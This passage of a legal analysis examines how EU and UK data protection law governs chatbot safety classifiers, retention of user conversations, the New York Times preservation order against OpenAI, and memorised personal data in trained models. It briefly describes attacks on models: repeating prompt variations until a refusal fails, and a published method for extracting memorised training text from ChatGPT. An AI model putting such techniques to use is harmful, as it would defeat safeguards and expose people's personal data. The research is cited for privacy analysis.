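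The final version is somewhat more favourable to companies. The first version advised that detection should avoid personal data as far as possible. According to the EDPB's report on its consultation, the Board now acknowledges that detection often needs such data and has added a paragraph on the legal basis for voluntary investigations. In their comment to the EDPB, the platform regulation scholars Martin Husovec and Daphne Keller had welcomed its attention to automated detection.

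DOT Europe, a trade association for internet companies, criticised the drafting process in its response to the consultation. It argued that joint guidelines from the EDPB and the European Board for Digital Services, where national DSA regulators meet, would have given companies more legal certainty. The EDPB met that board afterwards and changed parts of the text, mainly on recommender systems. The criticism still has some force, because a company can follow privacy guidance on detection closely and have no assurance that a DSA regulator will consider the result adequate.

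A larger problem for AI companies is that the guidelines deal with illegal content on intermediary services, while a safety classifier may also need to detect legal questions, such as how particle size affects the spread of an aerosol. The guidelines therefore apply to such a classifier only by analogy, though the underlying GDPR test is the same.

That test has three conditions, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests set out in their final version of 10 November:

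1. The company or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time.
2. The processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override that interest. This depends on the effects on them, what they could reasonably expect, and any safeguards.

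The company must carry out the assessment before it starts processing and should document it. It must also tell users which interest it is pursuing.

### Applying the test to a classifier for biological weapons

Suppose a company runs a classifier that scores every exchange with its chatbot by how likely the exchange is to help someone make a biological weapon. Above a certain score, the system blocks the answer and stores the exchange for review.

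A legitimate interest must be clear, lawful, and real rather than speculative. "Safety" is too vague, but preventing the use of this model to make biological weapons is clear and lawful. A developer has good evidence that this interest is real if its own tests show that its model can give a novice meaningful help, and much less if the model is small and performs no better than a textbook.

According to the EDPB, the Court of Justice held in a 2023 judgment against Meta that a private company cannot, in principle, claim an interest in helping the police prevent and prosecute crimes, because this is unrelated to its business. An AI company should therefore describe its interest as keeping its own product from causing harm, which is closely related to its business. It can also cite the interests of potential victims, since the GDPR recognises the interests of third parties.

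To show that scanning is necessary, the company has to consider alternatives, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, removing dangerous material from the training data, or limiting advanced biology features to verified scientists. Users sometimes get around refusals, and removing the material may make the model less useful for medicine. A classifier can therefore be necessary even if the company does all of these things, but this does not justify every design. If a classifier that deletes its scores within seconds stops nearly as many dangerous answers as one that stores every conversation for a year, the company has to explain what the extra storage achieves. It must also separately justify letting employees read flagged exchanges.

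The balancing step weighs the harm that scanning could prevent against its effects on users. The possible harm is enormous, and Article 55 of the AI Act confirms that EU legislators take such risks seriously. But the company scans everyone's conversations, including those of people who confide in a chatbot about illness or marriage. A clear notice makes users more likely to expect the scanning, though few read such notices. The EDPB also tells companies to pay particular attention to children. The consequences for users matter a great deal. Blocking one answer is a minor nuisance to a biology student, while closing her account or giving her name to the police could do lasting damage.

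On this reasoning, a classifier that covers a narrow subject, blocks answers in real time and keeps only flagged exchanges would probably be lawful. The case for a system that built a lasting risk profile of every user would be much weaker. No court has yet decided either question for a chatbot, so both conclusions are predictions.

If a company relies on legitimate interests, users can object to the processing under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Preventing mass deaths should normally be compelling enough, but the company still needs a procedure for considering objections, which it would not need if its basis were a legal obligation.

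### Hypothetical example: 100 million conversations

The balance also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, of which 10 are truly dangerous. The classifier detects 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
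| Harmless | about 100,000 | about 99,900,000 | 99,999,990 |

On average, the classifier flags about 100,010 conversations, of which 9.9 are dangerous, so a flagged conversation has about a 1 in 10,100 chance of being dangerous. The classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but almost every flag is false because dangerous conversations are so rare.

Human review is possible at this scale but tedious. If each review takes five minutes, the company needs about 8,300 hours of work a month, or roughly 52 full-time reviewers. Each of them would see a truly dangerous conversation about once in 105 working days. After months of false alarms, a reviewer may well dismiss a real one.

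A second, more careful classifier could reduce the number of false alarms. If it also detected 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9.8 dangerous ones would remain. This assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes, but a vaccine researcher's question that triggers a false alarm in the first is likely to trigger one in the second. People whose work or studies involve the subject may also trigger false alarms repeatedly.

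The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the number of dangerous conversations, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 10, about 1 flag in 100 would be correct. If there were only 10, the company would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 10 million harmless conversations for half of the flags to be correct.

The EDPB likewise warned that even a low error rate can produce many errors on very large services. Reviewing 100,000 conversations to find someone preparing an epidemic could still be a very good use of 52 people's time. But a flag alone is extremely weak evidence about the person who triggered it, so a company that closed every flagged account would punish about 10,000 innocent users for each guilty one.

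### Sensitive data and automated decisions

Passing the three-step test does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, because Article 9 has its own exceptions. The judgment against Meta made it harder to treat such data as incidental. If a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Chatbot conversations are full of symptoms and diagnoses, and a pathogen classifier will process many of them.

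One possible exception is explicit consent, but users must be free to refuse or withdraw it. Another covers a *substantial public interest* under EU or national law that provides suitable safeguards. The EDPB's final guidelines are more favourable to companies on this point, because they recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and accept that the DSA provides safeguards for it. However, the passage concerns hosting services that handle reports of illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA. An AI company that relied on it to scan lawful questions about viruses under the AI Act would be applying it far beyond that context.

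A chatbot provider could also argue from case law. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine cannot check every page for sensitive data in advance, and applied the prohibition only within the limits of the search engine's responsibilities and capabilities. The provider could ask for similar treatment of data it comes across by accident. But the Court was stricter with an online marketplace in *Russmedia* (2025), a case about a false advertisement that offered a woman's sexual services. Wünschelbaum reads the judgment as requiring a service to build in safeguards before sensitive data is published. In such a case, privacy law itself gives a company a reason to examine content. A chatbot provider could distinguish the case because a private chat publishes nothing.

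Article 22 of the GDPR also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Blocking one answer would rarely have such an effect, but closing an account that somebody uses for work might.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human reviews it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The EDPB applies this to content removal, explaining that a reviewer who relies heavily on the system's recommendation does not count as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to reach a different conclusion. In the hypothetical example, a reviewer could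 probably do this with five minutes for each conversation, but could not with ten seconds.

Companies consider this interpretation too wide. In its consultation response, Google (2025) called the Board's approach to significant effects "unreasonably expansive" and said it created ambiguity about removals and suspensions. The objection is persuasive for a single deleted comment, but less so for a ban from a general assistant that someone has come to depend on for study or work.

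The EDPB also expects most companies that scan for illegal content to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's rights. If high risks remain after safeguards, the company must consult its data protection authority before it starts scanning. This is one of the few ways an AI company can get a regulator's opinion on a classifier before deploying it.

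### Can the AI Act provide the legal basis?

If Article 55 of the AI Act counted as a legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, companies would not need to balance interests themselves, and users would have no right to object. But the EDPB requires such an obligation to be clear, precise and foreseeable, and the law must specify the circumstances and conditions under which it permits the processing. The processing must also be strictly necessary and proportionate.

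Article 55's general duty to mitigate systemic risks does not meet this standard. Wünschelbaum points out that a recital to the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law, identifies security duties as legal obligations for GDPR purposes. The AI Act has no comparable recital for Article 55. The Act also preserves the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties, so it would be especially difficult to read Article 55 as an order to scan everything where the provider is an intermediary service.

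The companies' best argument is an analogy with the protection of minors. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security. That duty is about as general as the one in Article 55 of the AI Act, yet the EDPB accepts it as a possible legal basis. An AI company could ask why its duty to prevent a biological attack should not be one too. This is partly because the Commission has issued detailed guidelines on Article 28, which make it easier to foresee what a platform will do.

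For AI models, the Code of Practice provides some of that detail. Wünschelbaum shows that EU courts interpret "law" broadly. In *NTH Haustechnik* (2026), the Court of Justice accepted case law as the source of a legal obligation, provided it was clear and foreseeable and set out the conditions for using the data. So the Code's voluntary status is a bigger weakness than its form. The GDPR requires an obligation "to which the controller is subject", but companies choose whether to join the Code and can comply with the AI Act by other means. The Code also lets signatories choose their monitoring methods, so scanning every conversation is rarely necessary to comply with it.

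The argument would be stronger if the Commission used its power under Article 56 of the AI Act to give a code general validity across the EU, but the text would still need to define who may scan what and for how long. For now, Article 55 and the Code are more useful as evidence in the three-step test, where they also help establish what users can reasonably expect.

The DSA also provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible criminal offences, according to recital 56, which the EDPB cites.

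### Britain's recognised legitimate interests

British law offers a more direct route. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a legal basis to the UK GDPR called *recognised legitimate interests*, which covers purposes that Parliament listed, including preventing and detecting crime, protecting national security, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people. A private company that processes data for one of these purposes must still show that the processing is necessary, but it does not have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, because Parliament has already done so.

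Developing a biological weapon is a crime in Britain, so the classifier in the example fits this list well. Other dangers that AI companies monitor fit less well. For example, a user who encourages a model to evade its developer's control may be creating a serious risk without committing a crime.

The new basis does not remove the restrictions on sensitive data. But Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 separately allows companies to process sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. The company usually needs a written policy on how it protects the data. The 2025 Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions, so the strictest limits now apply mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data.

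A company can therefore have fairly clear permission to run a classifier in London, while in Dublin the legality of the same classifier depends on the company's own balancing exercise. British users lose some protection as a result, since nobody has to ask whether the intrusion on them is proportionate to the benefit in the particular case. Most of their remaining protection comes from the necessity requirement, which should still rule out storing every conversation if a narrower system would do.

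### Scanning messages between people

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 further protects private messages in the EU by prohibiting providers from monitoring the content of communications without the users' consent, unless a law permits it. Providers cannot rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR instead, because its legal bases are unavailable where a special ePrivacy rule governs the processing, as Wünschelbaum explains.

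Until December 2020, messaging apps and webmail were outside the directive, and some of their providers voluntarily scanned for child abuse images. A change in the definition of communications services then brought them under it. The EU responded in 2021 with a temporary exception that let providers continue scanning for child sexual abuse, and later extended the exception to 3 April 2026.

The exception then lapsed for almost four months. Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission proposed, and talks with the member states failed. On 26 March, members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). From 4 April, a messaging company that wanted to keep scanning had no EU exception permitting it and, in many countries, no national one.

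The member states tried again in July with a new regulation. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, as the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records. The proposal survived because rejection at second reading needed at least 360 votes, as CADE's *European Parliament supports narrower ePrivacy derogation for detecting child sexual abuse* (2026) explains. Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and the member states accepted this. Regulation 2026/1881 took effect on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert.

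The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) reproduces the conditions of the revived exception. Providers may scan only to detect child sexual abuse, remove the material and report it. They must minimize errors and publish their false alarm rates every year. A person must confirm any previously unknown image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Technology that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out the substance of a message.

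The exception only lifts the ban in the ePrivacy Directive, as the recitals reproduced in Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026) show. A provider still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for the scanning itself.

The digital rights network EDRi opposes the regime as mass scanning of private messages by companies such as Microsoft and Meta. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), EDRi blames the failed talks on the member states and the Commission for refusing to change their positions on safeguards, and mocks the description of a rule more than five years old as temporary. This last complaint has some merit, because the regulation's recitals acknowledge that general monitoring of all users' communications interferes with their right to confidentiality when it is permanent, and each extension makes the scanning look more permanent. Supporters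 reply that voluntary detection helps the police find and rescue abused children, a benefit that the recitals also emphasise.

### Is a chat with a machine a private communication?

The ePrivacy rules probably do not protect an ordinary conversation with a chatbot in this way. EU telecoms law defines an interpersonal communications service as one that enables an exchange between a finite number of persons, who choose the recipients. A chatbot is not a person, and the company that runs it is closer to being the recipient of the user's messages, since it does not carry them to anybody else.

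A user might still argue that a chat is an interpersonal communication with OpenAI, because a recital to the telecoms code accepts that a company can take part in one if there is a natural person on at least one side. But the same recital excludes websites and exchanges between machines. Even if OpenAI is a party to the conversation, it is not intercepting somebody else's messages when it reads its own.

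The answer changes if several people can talk to one another in the same chat. Their messages to each other look like ordinary messaging, unless the feature is only a minor addition to another service. The company would then need every participant's consent or a legal exception to scan them. The 2026 exception covers only child sexual abuse, so it would not permit a classifier for biological weapons. Such a classifier would also have difficulty meeting the exception's condition on text scanning, because it has to understand what a conversation is about. The company could scan only messages addressed to the chatbot, but it might then miss a plan that people discuss among themselves.

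Scanning on the user's device does not avoid the directive, because a separate rule in it covers access to information on a phone or computer, whatever type of service the company runs. A company that checked prompts on the phone before the app sent them would generally need the user's consent, unless the check was strictly necessary for a service the user had requested.

### Estimating a user's age

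Companies also scan conversations to estimate users' ages. A system can infer from vocabulary, subjects and times of use that a user is probably 14, then switch on stricter settings. Content law encourages this. Article 35 of the DSA mentions age verification as a possible measure for the largest services, and Britain requires effective age checks for services that can generate pornography.

Privacy law restricts how companies scan conversations. The EDPB advises platforms against methods that allow unambiguous identification of their users, and against estimating and permanently storing a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 of the DSA alone. The EDPB added the word "alone" in the final version, after companies objected during the consultation that a service that cannot store an age range cannot adjust its settings as a child grows up. It now accepts that another legal basis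 may justify storage.

Article 28 itself does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. It also does not apply to search engines such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot use it as its legal basis for estimating ages in the main service. OpenAI would have to rely on legitimate interests and pass the three-step test, which is harder because its system must analyse adults' conversations to work out which users are children.

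## How long must conversations be kept, and when must they be deleted?

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep a conversation only as long as its purpose requires, with no fixed number of days. Few laws require a company to keep what its users write. AI laws mostly require records about models, so a company can usually comply with them and still delete its users' chats. The clearest conflict so far came in a New York copyright lawsuit, where a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

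### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

One conversation can serve several purposes, and storage limitation applies to each of them separately. An AI company may hold one copy so that the user can reread the chat and another so that staff can look for misuse. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer records into a test database to repair a fault, then kept the database for about 18 months. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the provider could not keep the test copy for longer than the testing and repairs required, even though it lawfully held the same records elsewhere. By the same logic, a safety copy of a chat needs its own end date. The company must also tell users how long it will keep their data, or how it decides.

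Storage limitation applies even if the user never asks for deletion. Article 17 adds a right to erasure on request. The company must then erase the data without undue delay if it no longer needs them, if the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing relied, if the person has successfully objected, or if the processing was unlawful. It has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can take two more months for complex requests.

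A company that wants to keep a chat despite a deletion request will usually cite a legal obligation, legal claims or overriding legitimate grounds. The exception for a legal obligation has the same territorial limit as the legal basis of that name, so a German tax rule requiring companies to keep invoices qualifies, but an American court order does not.

The exception for legal claims has no such geographical limit. It lets a company keep data it needs to establish, exercise or defend a claim, for example when a banned user threatens to sue. The mere possibility of a lawsuit should not be enough, because anyone might sue and the company could then keep every chat forever. In 2018, the EDPB took the same view of a similar exception for sending data outside the EU.

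When a user objects to safety monitoring, the company must erase the data unless it has compelling, overriding legitimate grounds for keeping them. A second 2023 ruling on SCHUFA shows how weighing interests can limit storage. After six months, Germany's public insolvency register deleted entries about people released from their debts, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. The Court held that SCHUFA's interests could not justify keeping the data longer than the public register did. There is no comparable public benchmark for chats, so a chatbot company has to justify its own retention period.

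### Which records the law requires

Several laws require companies to keep safety records for years. The table shows what each of them covers.

| Rule | What the company must keep | Period | Does it include users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it | None in the Act; the Code of Practice says 10 years after release for earlier versions | No |
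| Code of Practice, safety records | Evaluations, risk assessments and safeguards | At least 10 years after release | Not normally |
| Code of Practice, serious incidents | Relevant information about the incident | At least 5 years | Only those connected with the incident |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Possibly, depending on the system |
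| DSA, Article 34 | Supporting documents for risk assessments | At least 3 years | No |
| California's SB 53 | Full text of any safety information that the developer blacked out before publication | 5 years | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | 5 years | No |
| US federal law on child abuse reports | The contents of the report and related files that give context | 1 year | Yes, those in the report |

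Most of these rules concern the model or the company's own decisions. A file on how often testers got a model to explain nerve agents contains the testers' prompts, so the company can keep it for ten years without keeping anything users wrote. Deleting users' chats after 30 days does not breach the AI Act's documentation duty, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A company that cites these laws as its reason for storing chats is therefore overstating what they require.

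Incident records are the main exception among the rules for general-purpose models. If somebody uses a model in a serious cyberattack, the Code of Practice expects the provider to analyse the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. This analysis will probably contain the attacker's conversations, and perhaps data about victims. But the Code's five-year retention period is subject to other EU law, so the GDPR still applies. The provider could keep the prompts that explain the attack and remove the victims' names once it no longer needs them.

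The rule on logs applies to *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and not to ordinary chatbots. The Digital Omnibus postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. If a business builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, the logs must make it possible to trace how the tool worked. They may have to show which application the tool scored and when, but the Act does not generally require a full transcript. Where data protection law differs from the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, data protection law prevails.

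The American rule on child abuse material is much closer to a duty to keep chats. A provider that reports suspected material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, must preserve the report's contents for a year. In 2024, Congress raised the period from 90 days. The duty begins with a report, so companies need not store other conversations in case they turn out to be relevant. Some companies go further, even for business customers. OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for manual review even when the customer has an agreement that it will store nothing.

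An EU law requiring AI companies to store everybody's chats would probably fail in court. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of who had contacted whom for between six months and two years. Those records did not include the content of messages, whereas a chat log consists mainly of content.

### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other news publishers joined later. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations but was deleting some every day, and the publishers argued that evidence was disappearing.

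In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, and did not get a satisfactory answer. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from that point on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it.

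OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that this forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats were a small and probably unremarkable part of the total. Wang doubted that they were unremarkable. She had already asked OpenAI's lawyers about a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. Sidney Stein, the district judge above her, left the order in place on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

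The judges had a reasonable point that a sample of the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was if people who copy articles delete their chats more often than others do. But the court could have tested this without keeping every deleted chat, by using a random sample of them, stripped of names, to see whether they differed from the rest. Wang invited proposals of this kind in her ruling of 16 May, but the order stayed unchanged for more than four months.

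According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and businesses that used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

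OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which the parties negotiated and Wang approved on 9 October, still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. Several of those websites have Spanish or British addresses, so the order may still have covered a few European users.

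The publishers then sought the logs themselves. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), they asked for 120 million conversations in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it in November to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that chats that copied nothing were also relevant because they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. He considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access enough to protect users. He also rejected the argument that a court must choose the least burdensome method.

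That last point differs from the GDPR's necessity test, under which OpenAI's proposal to search first would have been an obvious alternative to consider. The publishers had a fair reply, since they could not have checked what a search missed if OpenAI had designed and run it.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The accusation covered the deletion of ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. American courts can penalise a company for losing electronic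 evidence that it should have kept once it expected a lawsuit, even if no judge had ordered the company to keep it. A short retention period protects users' privacy but exposes the company to this kind of accusation.

### The position of European users

The preservation order fits fairly easily with California's privacy law, which makes an exception for court orders. OpenAI had no such exception for users in the EU or the UK, because the EU GDPR recognises only legal duties under EU or member-state law, and the UK GDPR only those under UK law.

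OpenAI's best defence was the exception for legal claims, which does not specify where the claim must be brought. Nobody could tell which deleted chats mattered without examining them, and keeping them locked away intruded on users less than reading them would have. The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI kept everybody's deleted chats, including those that had nothing to do with newspaper articles, such as a woman's chat about her divorce. A sample would have answered the judges' question about deleted chats, so it is difficult to see why keeping all of them was necessary.

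If that is right, the order put OpenAI in direct conflict with the GDPR for most of the deletions it covered in Europe. OpenAI obeyed the judge rather than its European users while it appealed. The October agreement exempted European chats, which implies that OpenAI had kept them until then. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say whether the order violated the GDPR, only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards.

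Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over logs containing personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though a company may have another legal ground for the transfer. For foreign lawsuits, the EDPB advises companies to consider anonymous data first, and then data without direct identifiers. OpenAI's removal of names follows this advice only in part, because someone who describes her job, village and illness in one chat may be recognisable without her name.

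### What the companies keep by default

The three largest consumer chatbots have quite different published retention periods. The table compares them as they stood in late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
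|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed period; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Google's general deletion periods apply |
| Flagged or reviewed chat | No fixed period for banned content or accounts | Chat up to 2 years, safety score up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a human has reviewed it |
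| Copy for improving models | De-identified copies can outlast deletion | De-identified copies up to 5 years, if the user allows this use | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |

Google's automatic deletion fits storage limitation best. OpenAI keeps a saved chat until somebody deletes it. This suits people who return to old chats but is harder to defend for accounts abandoned years ago. The French data protection authority fined the messaging service Discord €800,000 in 2022, partly because it still held about 2.5 million French accounts unused for over three years.

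The companies also differ over *temporary chats*, which do not appear in the user's history. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, while Google keeps them for 72 hours, partly to protect its users and the public. A regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI why it needs ten times as long. One possible answer is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this reason for storing business customers' prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, citing attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. However, Google may keep some temporary chats for more than 72 hours, since it reserves the right to keep some data longer to prevent abuse.

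Anthropic is the most precise of the three about how long it keeps flagged chats. It states a maximum of two years, so users and regulators can judge whether that is too long. OpenAI gives only its purpose for keeping them, which is to protect its services from fraud, abuse and other violations. This may satisfy the duty to inform users, because the GDPR lets a company that cannot give a period state the criteria for setting it instead, but it gives users little idea of how long their chats will be kept.

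Keeping safety scores for seven years, as Anthropic does, is more questionable than keeping chats for two. After two years, the company may still hold a score that marks someone as a likely violator but no longer have the chat that produced it. Nobody can then check whether the classifier was right, and the user cannot contest the score. The company could reduce the problem by unlinking old scores from accounts, and it could still study how its classifiers perform.

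Google keeps reviewed chats even after the user deletes them, because it has disconnected them from her account. This protects her from anyone who looks her up by name, but it also makes it hard for her to get the chats erased. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can no longer identify a person need not honour most of her data rights unless she supplies information that identifies her. She might have to quote a distinctive sentence from a chat so that Google could find it.

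A company that wants to keep flagged chats for a long time has a strong reason to check its flags first. The hypothetical classifier in the previous section flagged about 100,000 conversations a month, about 10 of them dangerous. If the company kept them all for two years, it would hold about 2.4 million at any time, roughly 240 of them dangerous. If it kept only those that a second classifier had confirmed, it would hold about 24,000 and lose almost none of the dangerous ones.

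### A flagged chat that the user deletes

Suppose a woman in Germany asks a chatbot about her asthma on Monday. In 38 messages she describes her symptoms and medicines, and in two she asks how particle size affects how deeply an aerosol reaches the lungs. The company's biological weapons classifier flags those two. She deletes the chat on Tuesday, before any employee has looked at it.

| Data | What happens after Tuesday | Ground |
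|---|---|---|
| The chat in her history | The company must erase it without undue delay | It kept the chat so that she could return to it, and that purpose has ended |
| The two flagged messages and the score | They may stay while the company reviews them | Legitimate interests |
| The other 38 messages in the safety copy | They must go, except for what a reviewer needs to understand the flagged ones | Data minimisation |
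| A note such as "has asthma" in the chatbot's memory | It may stay until she deletes it, if the company has told her that memory is separate | Contract, or her consent |
| A de-identified copy for training | It may stay only if nobody can identify her from it | The GDPR does not cover anonymous data |
| The record of her deletion | It may stay | The company must be able to show that it complied |

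The 38 messages are the most sensitive part because they contain health data. The company would need one of the exceptions in Article 9 to keep them. The easiest option is to remove them from the safety copy. If the safety system can only store whole conversations, the problem is in its design, and a longer privacy notice will not solve it. Anthropic's rule covers inputs and outputs "if your chat or session is flagged", which could include an entire chat.

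On Thursday a reviewer reads the two messages and concludes they are harmless. The company no longer needs them to investigate her, so it should delete them promptly, even if its policy allows two years for flagged chats. It can still count the false alarm in its statistics. If it wants to use her messages to improve the classifier, it needs to justify that as a separate purpose. Google's notice, for example, lists updating safety classifiers among its legitimate interests.

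The outcome changes if the reviewer finds that the messages belong to a series of attempts, from several accounts, to obtain instructions for spreading a pathogen. The company then bans the account and may keep the relevant messages to recognise the same person if she returns, answer her appeal and defend itself if she sues. Preventing such an attack would normally justify keeping them even if she objects, but that justification weakens over time, so the company should set a date to review the case again.

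She could also delete her chat while an order like Wang's is in force. American law would then require the company to keep all 40 messages, including those about her asthma, and the company could not cite any European law requiring it to keep them. It could block its safety staff and training systems from accessing the chat, and ask the judge to exempt European users. OpenAI took more than four months to get such an exemption.

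## Can personal data be erased from a trained model?

The only reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model is to train the model again without it. A company can delete a stored chat within weeks, but that doesn't change a model already trained on the chat. Regulators disagree about whether leaving the model unchanged breaches the GDPR, because they disagree about whether the model contains personal data.

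### How a model memorises

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the software adjusts the weights to make the right answer a little more likely. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but not the last four digits of a plumber's phone number, which the model can get right only by retaining them in some form.

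Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

When a model learns a plumber's phone number from a web page, the number is not stored in any single place in the model. Each training adjustment changes many weights slightly, and later adjustments build on earlier ones. Deleting the page from the training set therefore affects only models that the company trains afterwards.

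Researchers have recovered personal data from trained models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2 and checked the 1,800 that seemed most likely to be memorised. They found 604 memorised passages, 32 of which contained contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to reproduce training text instead. They collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

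### Are the weights personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority has taken the clearest position against treating model weights as personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) notes that a model handles text in fragments. The invented name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The authority argues that these fragments, unlike an IP address or a vehicle number, do not point to a particular person or object. It also argues that extracting personal data takes expertise and access to the training data, so extraction may not count as a means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

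On this view, people can demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A business would also be allowed to use a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

The EDPB rejected the general claim five months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that, for every person in the training data, there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model, or that the data could come out in response to a query, even by accident. Authorities may expect less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can use than from one that anybody can download.

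If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation. If the model still contains personal data, another business that deploys it should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. In serious cases, an authority may order the developer to erase the training set or even the model, if that is proportionate.

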